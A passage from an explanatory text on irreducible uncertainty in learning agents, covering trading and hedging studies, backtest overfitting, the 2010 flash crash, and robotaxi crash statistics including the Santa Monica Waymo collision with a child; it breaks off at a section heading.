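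When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions instead, they ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy blames the noise, but in a later note adds that a flaw in the training method weakens all the outcome-based results. The method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and scores each by

$$\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between answers. With two forecasts for the roll of a six, the lower one gets +1 on five rolls out of six and −1 on the other, an average of +2/3, even if the higher forecast is exactly right. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards zero. Without the division, the rare six would cost the lower forecast enough to make up for its frequent small wins. This flaw tends to make forecasts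 too extreme, so it probably doesn't explain why Levy's models retreated to 50%.

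## Trading: learning to hedge what cannot be forecast

A trading agent can reduce its risk even when it can't forecast prices. It can transfer part of a possible loss to someone else, which the delivery car can't do with a collision, or it can own so many assets that no single one can cause a large loss.

### Why price changes are hard to predict

If everybody knew that a share priced at 100 today would cost 102 tomorrow, traders would buy it today until the price was close to 102, leaving almost no rise for tomorrow. Later price changes come mostly from news nobody expected. Traders also react to one another. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, people would start buying on Thursdays, and the Friday rise would shrink.

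In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) use about 300 indicators to describe cryptocurrency markets at five-minute intervals. Nearly identical market states preceded very different price moves. They attribute this to inherent uncertainty, but they say in the appendix that the indicators don't capture enough of the market's state. Better indicators might therefore remove some of this uncertainty.

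Prices are partly predictable. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information, because then nobody would earn anything by gathering it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less once the original study's data ended and 58% less after publication, though much of the return remained. The first drop suggests that some of the original results were luck, and the further drop fits the idea that traders reduce a pattern's returns by trading on it once they know about it.

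The size of price moves is easier to predict than their direction, because turbulent periods tend to last. In *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, Kumar (2026) tracked the implied volatility of Bitcoin options, the size of future price swings that option prices imply. Implied volatility peaked near 111% during the 2021 boom, then declined gradually through 2022 and 2023.

Even a real pattern may be too weak to use. Suppose a share moves up or down by 1% every day, and a signal gives the right direction on 51 days out of 100. The signal explains only 0.04% of the variance, and following it earns 0.02% a day on average. If the signal's direction varies at random, the trader reverses the position on half the days, and each reversal takes two trades, one to close the old position and one to open the new. If each trade costs 0.02%, trading uses up the entire gain.

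### Spreading risk and passing it on

An investor who can't predict which assets will do badly can still own many of them. If $N$ assets have equal shares in a portfolio, each has volatility $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of its yearly return), and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the volatility of the portfolio is

$$\sigma_p = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho}.$$

With a volatility of 20% per asset and a correlation of 0.3, this gives the following figures.

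| Number of assets | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16.1% |
| 10 | 12.2% |
| 100 | 11.1% |
| No limit | 10.95% |

The assets' separate ups and downs partly cancel out, but the movements they share remain. Correlations often rise in a crisis, when investors most need diversification. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 100 assets would have a volatility of 17.9%, so the investor would lose most of the benefit.

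A hedge can reduce the common part as well. Let $X$ be the exposure, such as an airline's fuel bill, and $Y$ the price of something the airline can trade, such as oil futures. The airline holds $h$ units of $Y$ against $X$. The variance of $X-hY$ is lowest at $h=\rho\,\sigma_X/\sigma_Y$, where it equals

$$\sigma_X^2(1-\rho^2).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this leaves 19% of the variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. If the fuel bill typically varied by \$10 million without the hedge, it would still vary by about \$4.4 million with it. Reducing that to \$1 million would require a correlation of 0.995. The airline also has to estimate the correlation from past data, so it faces knowledge uncertainty about how well its hedge will work.

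Hedging moves a loss to whoever takes the other side of the trade. The delivery company can similarly move the financial cost of a collision to an insurer, but insurance does not reduce the number of people the car hits.

### How deep hedging works

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If a bank has sold a call with a fixed price of 100, it owes 20 if the share ends at 120 and nothing if the share ends below 100. The bank can protect itself by holding some shares and adjusting the number as the price moves. The Black–Scholes formula gives this number, called the *delta*. With constant volatility, no trading costs and continuous trading, this hedge would match the option's payoff exactly. Real traders pay costs, trade at intervals and face changing volatility, so some risk remains.

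Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, train neural networks to choose the trades instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Simulate many price paths. Their main example uses the Heston model, in which volatility itself changes at random, and covers 30 days with one decision per day.
2. On each day of each path, give a network the market data and the current holdings, and let it choose the new holdings.
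3. At the end of the path, calculate the profit or loss,
$$PL = p_0 - Z + \sum_k \delta_k\,(S_{k+1}-S_k) - C,$$
where $p_0$ is the price the bank charged for the option, $Z$ is what it owes, $\delta_k$ is its holding on day $k$, $S_k$ is the share price, and $C$ is the total cost of trading.
4. Apply a risk measure, such as CVaR or entropic risk, to the results from many paths.
5. Adjust the networks to lower the risk, repeat, and test them on new paths.

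The profit formula shows how each holding affects the result, so the computer can calculate how to change the networks instead of using trial and error.

In one experiment there were no trading costs, and the networks could also trade a contract whose value depends on volatility. A perfect hedge would have been possible with continuous trading, but not with one trade a day. The option's average cost was 1.69. The bank had to charge 1.94 to bring the average loss over the worst half of outcomes down to zero, and 3.49 to do the same for the worst 1%. The networks trained on the worst 1% had smaller extreme losses, but did worse on average.

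A bank that refused any risk of loss would have no options business, like the car that refuses every trip. Buehler and colleagues cite a proof that, in the Black–Scholes model with trading costs proportional to the amount traded, the cheapest hedge that guarantees no loss on a call option costs as much as the share. For a share at 100, the bank would have to charge 100 for an option worth about 2.

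The builder also has to choose the simulator carefully, because if simulated shares tend to rise, an agent can improve its score by buying extra shares, which is a bet on the market and not a hedge. Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained their agent on prices with no upward trend, so that it could improve only by reducing variance and costs.

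### The newest tests

Colombi and colleagues' agent hedges a call option with the share and a second option, which offsets the effect of changes in volatility. They compared it with two formulas, one that uses only the share and one that uses both instruments. The table gives results on 10,000 simulated paths, as percentages of the initial share price. The score is the average profit minus the variance.

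| Trading costs (share / option) | Method | Average profit | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% / 1% | Formula, share only | −0.047 | 1.719 | −3.00 |
| | Formula, both instruments | −0.170 | 0.249 | −0.23 |
| | Learned | −0.080 | 0.429 | −0.26 |
| 0.05% / 5% | Formula, share only | −0.256 | 1.776 | −3.41 |
| | Formula, both instruments | −0.841 | 0.482 | −1.07 |
| | Learned | −0.350 | 0.460 | −0.56 |

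Most of the improvement came from adding the second instrument. Learning helped when trading was expensive, because the agent traded less, but the formula was slightly better when costs were low.

Colombi and colleagues then applied agents trained in simulation to S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022. Both two-instrument methods roughly halved the spread of results compared with hedging with the index alone. The learned hedge had a smaller spread than the two-instrument formula at similar cost, mostly because it did better in turbulent periods. It also held more of the second option, as a hedge based on the Heston model would. Part of its advantage may therefore come from training on data simulated with the Heston model, since the formula it was compared with uses Black–Scholes.

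Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, instead trained agents on real S&P 500 option prices and tested them on each year from 2015 to 2023, training only on data from before that year. Even the standard Black–Scholes hedge varied greatly in quality, leaving 24% of the option's variance unhedged in 2015, 11% in 2020 and less than 1% in 2023.

The agents significantly reduced downside variance, which counts only bad results, in seven of the nine years by hedging less than the Black–Scholes formula gives. When the index falls, implied volatility usually rises, which limits the option's loss, so a smaller hedge is enough. This effect was weak in 2022. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agents' hedges recovered only 92% of the average loss on the option, while the Black–Scholes hedge recovered about 101%. The agents scored significantly worse that year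 on the reward they had trained for. In 2023, their overall variance was about 69% higher than with the Black–Scholes hedge, although much of the increase came from unusually good results. Zernikov set trading costs to zero, so the study doesn't show whether the agents would have kept their advantage after costs.

Kumar's test includes costs and gives less favourable results. Kumar compared three neural networks with three classical methods on Bitcoin options. The best classical method, the Whalley–Wilmott no-trade band, adjusts the holdings only when they drift too far from the Black–Scholes delta. The figures are in dollars per episode of up to 24 hours.

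| Method | Average profit | Average of worst 5% | Trading cost | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–Scholes | −38.82 | −885 | 9.70 | 20.4 |
| No-trade band | −30.16 | −864 | 7.91 | 2.5 |
| Network with memory | −47.34 | −966 | 9.97 | 20.4 |
| Same, with a penalty on trading | −47.24 | −977 | 9.43 | 20.4 |
| Simpler network, larger penalty | −50.90 | −995 | 9.63 | 20.4 |

Kumar writes that the networks did worse than Black–Scholes on every measure, but the two with a penalty had slightly lower costs. None of the networks learned to leave its holdings unchanged. The penalty made one network's trades smaller but no less frequent.

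The 11,546 test episodes come from only 16 days, and all options on the same day depend on the same Bitcoin price. Kumar allowed for this by resampling whole days, and the penalised network with memory still did significantly worse than the no-trade band. The network's gap to Black–Scholes was not quite significant. Kumar suggests that 8,922 training episodes may have been too few, since studies that use simulation often have 100,000 or more.

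Colombi and colleagues also favour simulation because real data are scarce. However, they report that Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) compared the two kinds of training on intraday S&P 500 prices and got better results from real data. A builder could use simulation for enough training data and keep real prices for testing, with the no-trade band as the benchmark.

### FineFT: recognising unfamiliar markets

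Qin and colleagues' system, FineFT, trades cryptocurrency futures for profit rather than to hedge an existing exposure. Futures let a trader take a position worth several times the money deposited. FineFT takes positions worth five times its deposit, so a 20% move in the wrong direction would wipe out the deposit.

It has two training stages, followed by a trading stage. First, several numbered networks learn to estimate the value of each action. After an initial period of shared training, each piece of experience mainly updates the network that predicted it best and those with neighbouring numbers, so that different networks specialise in different markets. In the second stage, the researchers select the most profitable network for each of several market types, such as rising or falling prices. For each type, they also train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses market data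 and then reconstructs them, with poor results when the data are unfamiliar.

During trading, these autoencoders determine which specialist takes over. If recent data differ too much from what all of them were trained on, a cautious rule applies instead. It opens no new positions and closes the current one if its loss exceeds 5%. This addresses knowledge uncertainty, but it offers little protection when a familiar-looking market falls by chance, and a sudden drop can push the loss past 5% before the system sells.

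The researchers used five-minute data on four cryptocurrencies from 2022 and 2023. They trained the system on the first year, tuned it on the next six months and tested it on the last six. The next table compares FineFT with whichever of 12 other methods had the highest return. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Currency | FineFT: return | FineFT: drawdown | Most profitable rival: return | Same rival: drawdown |
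|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot (DOT) | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

Qin and colleagues claim that FineFT had the highest profit on two currencies and the lowest risk on all four, but their results show the highest profit only on Bitcoin. On Polkadot and Ether, a cautious distributional agent had drawdowns of only about 5% and 6%, though it also lost about that much money. FineFT combined good returns with moderate drawdowns. This may be partly because it traded cautiously, since it followed its cautious rule for most of the Bitcoin test.

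The backtest includes fees and the cost of using up the best available offers. It can show what the system would have earned if its orders had no further effect on the market, but not how other traders would have responded or how the system would do in another period. The tests on the four currencies cover the same six months, so they are not independent. Qin and colleagues also report good results on corn and stock-index futures.

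### How long skill takes to show

The usual measure of a trading strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. After $T$ years, the t-statistic for whether the average differs from zero is about

$$t \approx \text{Sharpe ratio}\times\sqrt{T}.$$

Researchers often require a value of 2. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is a respectable figure, this takes

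$$T=\left(\frac{2}{0.5}\right)^2=16\text{ years}.$$

Even then, about half of such strategies will fall below 2 by chance. The trader would have to wait 36 years for five in six of them to exceed 2. Recording returns daily doesn't help. It gives about 252 times as many observations, but the Sharpe ratio of a single day is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{252}$, and the two effects cancel out.

For FineFT's half-year test, the formula converts the reported Sharpe ratios of 2.55, 2.13, 1.74 and 1.08 into t-statistics of about 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8, all below 2. Qin and colleagues report significant differences on daily figures, but they were testing whether FineFT beat the other methods, not whether it makes money over the long run.

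The formula also assumes that the record contains a fair sample of losses. Suppose a strategy earns 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It loses 0.22% a month on average, yet 48% of traders who use it will have no losing month in their first three years. Like the fast car, they haven't yet had the rare bad outcome. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) credits Bailey and López de Prado (2012) with a more general formula for the minimum length of a track record, which requires longer records when returns are prone to large losses.

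### When luck looks like skill

The best result from many backtests tends to be too high for the same reason as an agent's highest value estimate. If a researcher tests worthless strategies whose results are independent and roughly normal, the best one will have, on average, about the following Sharpe ratio.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio in a 1-year test | Best Sharpe ratio in a 10-year test |
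|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With 100 tries, the chance that at least one t-statistic exceeds 2 is 90%. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to improve trading programs, cites a proof that the best Sharpe ratio from $N$ independent tries grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$. A learning agent makes this problem worse, because every random seed, reward function and network size that its builder tries is another chance to get a good result by luck.

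The main result of *VST* (2026) is a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for 20 portfolios selected from 852, and the paper warns that correcting for the size of the search would lower this figure. All 20 had scored between 1.50 and 1.98 during development, and only 47 of the 852 exceeded the paper's estimate of what luck alone would produce. This suggests that the selection was not pure luck, though it doesn't establish how much of the 0.71 would last.

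Even a single strategy can look better than it is if its builder fits it to past data. In a case study in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025), a strategy fitted to ten years of data was expected to keep only 30% of its Sharpe ratio on later data.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes two common corrections for trying many strategies. White's Reality Check resamples the data to test whether the best strategy did better than chance would explain, given all the strategies the researcher tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio raises the required score according to the number of tries and the shape of the returns. Both need a complete count of the tries, including those the researcher abandoned. The paper adds that the same strategy can have different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, an error that neither correction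 removes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* later that year.

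According to their report, a large investor had decided to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about \$4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them on. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Because the program's sales were tied to trading volume, this activity made it sell faster, as if the market could absorb more.

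For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600 in the next, even if no new buyer has arrived.

Some of what happened was chance from the investor's point of view. The investor couldn't know how nervous other traders would be that afternoon, when many were worried about Greek government debt, or exactly when buyers would withdraw. But the selling rule was a design choice, and a price limit or a minimum duration would have slowed the sales without any forecast of the crash. The futures exchange had a similar safeguard, which stopped trading for five seconds when further orders threatened to push the price down too far. Futures prices steadied and began to recover after the pause.

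The importance of the selling program is disputed. The exchange's operator, CME Group, objected that the investor's sales made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. In 2015, US authorities charged a trader in London with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders.

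The selling program followed a fixed rule, but a learning agent could learn a similar one if it trained only on recorded prices, which don't fall when the agent sells. Buehler and colleagues' method lets a builder add the agent's effect on prices to the simulator. They think the hardest part is modelling how trades in one instrument affect the prices of others. In 2010, the fall spread from futures to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent.

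## Driving among pedestrians: judging a system that will sometimes collide

Unlike a trader, who can hedge against unpredictable prices, a car that can't predict a pedestrian's movements can only leave itself time and room to stop. At any useful speed, this will sometimes not be enough. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the car's collision rate is acceptable and, after a collision, whether a better system would have prevented it.

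### Why pedestrians are hard to predict

A forecasting program typically uses a pedestrian's positions over the last few seconds to predict where she will be over the next few. If she is behind a van, the program has no positions to work from and can only estimate how often people step out in such places. Even in plain view, she may change her mind, for example because her phone rings. People who have moved identically so far may also be heading for different places.

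Suppose a pedestrian reaches the kerb and is equally likely to stop or keep walking. The forecast with the lowest average squared error puts her halfway between where she would be if she stopped and where she would be if she kept walking, so it is wrong in either case.

| Seconds ahead | Distance between the two outcomes | Error of the halfway forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 2.8 m | 1.4 m |
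| 4 | 5.6 m | 2.8 m |

All of this error is inherent unless the car can detect some sign of her intention, such as a glance at the traffic. Modern programs therefore predict several paths and give each a probability. The probability that she will enter the car's lane matters more than the average error in metres.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers have long tested pedestrian forecasts on ETH/UCY, a set of recordings from public places. A program is given 3.2 seconds of movement and makes 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds, of which only the closest is scored. By that measure, the best recent programs are typically off by about 0.2 metres on average over the 4.8 seconds, and by 0.3 to 0.4 metres at the end.

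This scoring hides most of the inherent uncertainty. Suppose a pedestrian's future position scatters around a known point with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, and a program has the exact distribution. Its best single guess will still be off by 1.25 metres on average, and no better program could reduce that error. If the program draws 20 guesses from the distribution, the closest will be off by only about half a metre. But a car can't use the closest guess to decide when to brake, because there is no way to tell which guess is closest until the pedestrian has moved.

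The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, covers longer periods and allows six guesses. Its tolerances, beyond which a guess counts as a miss, increase with the time ahead. For somebody at walking pace or slower, they are:

| Seconds ahead | Tolerance sideways | Tolerance along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 | 0.9 m | 1.8 m |
| 8 | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |

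A forecast of where a pedestrian will be 8 seconds ahead can count as correct even if it places her on the pavement when she is in the road.

Ordinary recordings contain only one future for each past, so they can't show how much of the prediction error is irreducible. For *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang and colleagues (2020) recreated street scenes in a simulator and asked several people to continue the same pedestrian's walk. This shows that one past can have several plausible futures, but not how often real pedestrians would choose each. Schöller and colleagues (2020) found that assuming people keep their present speed and direction could beat the neural networks of the time on the ETH/UCY pedestrian datasets. Those networks had therefore learned little of use from past positions, though better programs or camera data on posture and gaze might improve predictions.

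When pedestrians are hidden, the car's speed can matter more than the forecast. *Qualia as control-theoretic constructs for autonomous agents* describes a simulation in which the best controller collided on 13.1% of runs in a hard scenario with two hidden pedestrians. In 89% of these collisions, both people emerged at once while the car was going faster than 72 km/h, and the paper concludes that, given the braking limits, no controller could have avoided a collision. That conclusion takes the speed as given, but with the paper's braking limit of 8 m/s² and delay of 0.05 seconds, a car needs 26 metres to stop from 72 km/h and less than 5 metres from 30 km/h. The paper's comparison of controllers is also weak evidence about real cars, because in an easier scenario a standard emergency-braking program collided three times as often as a car that didn't react at all.

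### What a clean test record proves

Before deployment, a builder may want to show that a car's collision probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per pass. As before, the chance of $n$ clean, independent passes is $(1-p)^n$ if each has collision probability $p$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

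If a system makes $n$ passes without a collision, its collision probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 passes without a collision, and more if there are collisions during the test.

| Collisions in the test | Upper limit on the rate | Passes needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
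| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The builder has to fix the length of the test in advance. Extending it after each collision until the result looks good enough would give a bad car extra chances to pass.

The slow delivery car, with a collision probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 per pass, would complete 30,000 passes without a collision only 5% of the time. A car needs a true rate of about 1 in 134,000 to have an 80% chance of meeting this test. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a car is worse than the limit.

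The rule also helps interpret real records. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three of its cities through June 2026, and describes each result as a 100% reduction compared with human drivers.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit from the 3/n rule, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
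| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars do better than the benchmark, but the Atlanta record isn't. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have had no such crash over the Atlanta distance about 15% of the time.

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, and its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three of these crashes, and Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

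All these calculations assume that neither the car nor the traffic changes. A software update may make the old miles irrelevant, and a clean record on weekdays may not carry over to Saturdays. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes to avoid billions of test miles by using 118 selected situations, with weights that turn passes and failures into an accident rate. The estimated rate depends on how the situations are selected and weighted. Passing 118 randomly drawn, unweighted cases would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

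### Deciding whether a collision was chance or choice

The first question after a collision is whether a feasible policy would have avoided it. On the street with the parked cars, the fast car hits half the people who step out and the slow car hits one in ten. Driving slowly would therefore have prevented at least 4 of every 5 fast collisions, because the people both cars would hit are at most one in ten of those who step out, which is one fifth of those the fast car hits. The figure is exactly 4 in 5 if everyone hit at low speed would also be hit at high speed.

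This gives a probability of 80% for a fast collision about which nothing else is known. The car's recordings can often show whether the lower speed would have prevented a particular collision. If they show that the pedestrian appeared 10 metres ahead and the car could have stopped in 6 metres from the lower speed, then the lower speed would have prevented it. If she appeared 2 metres ahead, the car would probably have hit her anyway, although a slower impact would have hurt her less.

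As with the minimum harm probability, the policy may use only what the car could have known. Braking a second before this pedestrian appeared would have saved her, but a car can do that only by braking at every parked van. An investigator who recommends this has to count the delays and rear-end collisions it would cause. The comparison should also include choices made long before the trip, such as the sensors and the route.

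### What robotaxi crash records show

The largest body of evidence concerns Waymo. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo employs the researchers and now publishes newer figures using the same methods.

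The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

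A third comparison uses insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than human drivers in the latest generation of cars. Newer vehicles alone therefore don't explain the difference.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
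|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes with pedestrian injuries | −92% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | −68% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes with injuries | −81% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | −92% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | −82% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injury | −95% |
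| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with pedestrian injuries | −93% |

The pedestrian result is based on 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance variation in the 7 crashes, the reduction is probably between 84% and 97%. The result for serious injuries is based on 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected, which gives a range of about 85% to 99%. Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain either result, but the comparison with the benchmark may be unfair.

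Differences in reporting could make the comparison unfair. Companies have to report far more minor crashes than human drivers do, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74% rather than 82%. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times also warn that companies have an incentive to underreport. Waymo answers that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury and that the regulator can check.

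Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers every US operator, found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which explains about 42% of the difference in how often somebody is hurt in driverless and human-driven crashes. This weakens comparisons of injuries in general but hardly affects comparisons of pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

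The data also cover a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. Collision Repair Mag points out that IIHS had to leave out freeways, and that its result for Austin, 4% more crashes than human drivers, comes from only 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so the 4% difference is not meaningful. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives but not for the time of day. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel.

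None of this says much about other companies. IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Part of this fall may come from a change in reporting rules, since IIHS explains that the US regulator stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents over the same period.

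A low average can also hide a repeated mistake. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that had kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one of 19 cases that Austin's schools recorded, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. A stopped bus with flashing red lights is visible and the law defines what it means, so such failures have little to do with inherent risk. They can also occur in every car that runs the same software.

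The human average is a useful benchmark for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, because without them people would mostly make the same trips with human drivers. But it doesn't show how much avoidable harm is left. If human drivers hit somebody on 10 of every 10,000 passes along the street with the parked cars, the fast delivery car would hit people half as often, and 4 in 5 of its collisions would still be avoidable.

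### How much of this is reinforcement learning

These records describe how whole vehicles perform, and the companies disclose only part of how they train the vehicles. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that in late 2025 Waymo described how its cars combine fast and slow AI components to predict what other road users will do. A system can learn this kind of prediction from recordings, without reinforcement learning.

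Reinforcement learning is better documented in research. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall and colleagues, 2018) used it to teach a real car to follow a lane on a quiet road. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by researchers at Waymo and elsewhere, showed that adding reinforcement learning to imitation of human drivers made a simulated car safer in difficult situations. Neither result shows how much of a robotaxi's behaviour on public roads comes from reinforcement learning. A builder can use the crash records as a model for evaluating an agent, but not as evidence that reinforcement learning produced the low crash rates.

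### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision closely resembled the street example. According to the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and ran across the road, past a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, and it braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital.

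In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The claim is plausible. If the car and an attentive human driver both braked at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car would have needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human would have needed 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so the claim would be true if the car began braking 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have. But Waymo's post doesn't include the reconstruction or the reaction time used in it, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed.

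The comparison also covers only what happened once the child was visible. To find out whether a lower speed would have helped, one can use the formula for constant braking,

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2bd,$$

where $v_0$ is the speed before braking, $b$ the deceleration and $d$ the distance covered while braking. Waymo's own figures give $2bd = 17^2-6^2 = 253$ in units of mph squared. A car going 15 mph needs only $15^2 = 225$ to stop. If it had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching the child, and so would any car going slower than about 15.9 mph. It would also have had slightly more room, because it would have covered less ground before the brakes took effect.

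The conclusion is sensitive to the impact speed. If the car hit the child at 9 mph, $2bd$ was only 208, and a car going 15 mph would have hit her at about 4 mph. But she had already crossed most of the car's width, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than 2 seconds per 100 metres. The collision happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so 17 mph was legal. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone. The car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 with gentle acceleration.

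The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the car's choice of speed. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car could have slowed down in response to all of these before the child came into view.

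William Riggs of the University of San Francisco made the opposite comparison in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He pointed out that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit near schools, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. He is probably right that many human drivers would have done worse, but that doesn't tell us whether Waymo could have done better without giving up much.

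The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March 2026, does not determine a probable cause, and the agency's list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* shows the case as still in progress. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says that, in the agency's view, the system responded within its programmed capabilities, but the preliminary account contains no such finding.

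### Standards for the remaining risk

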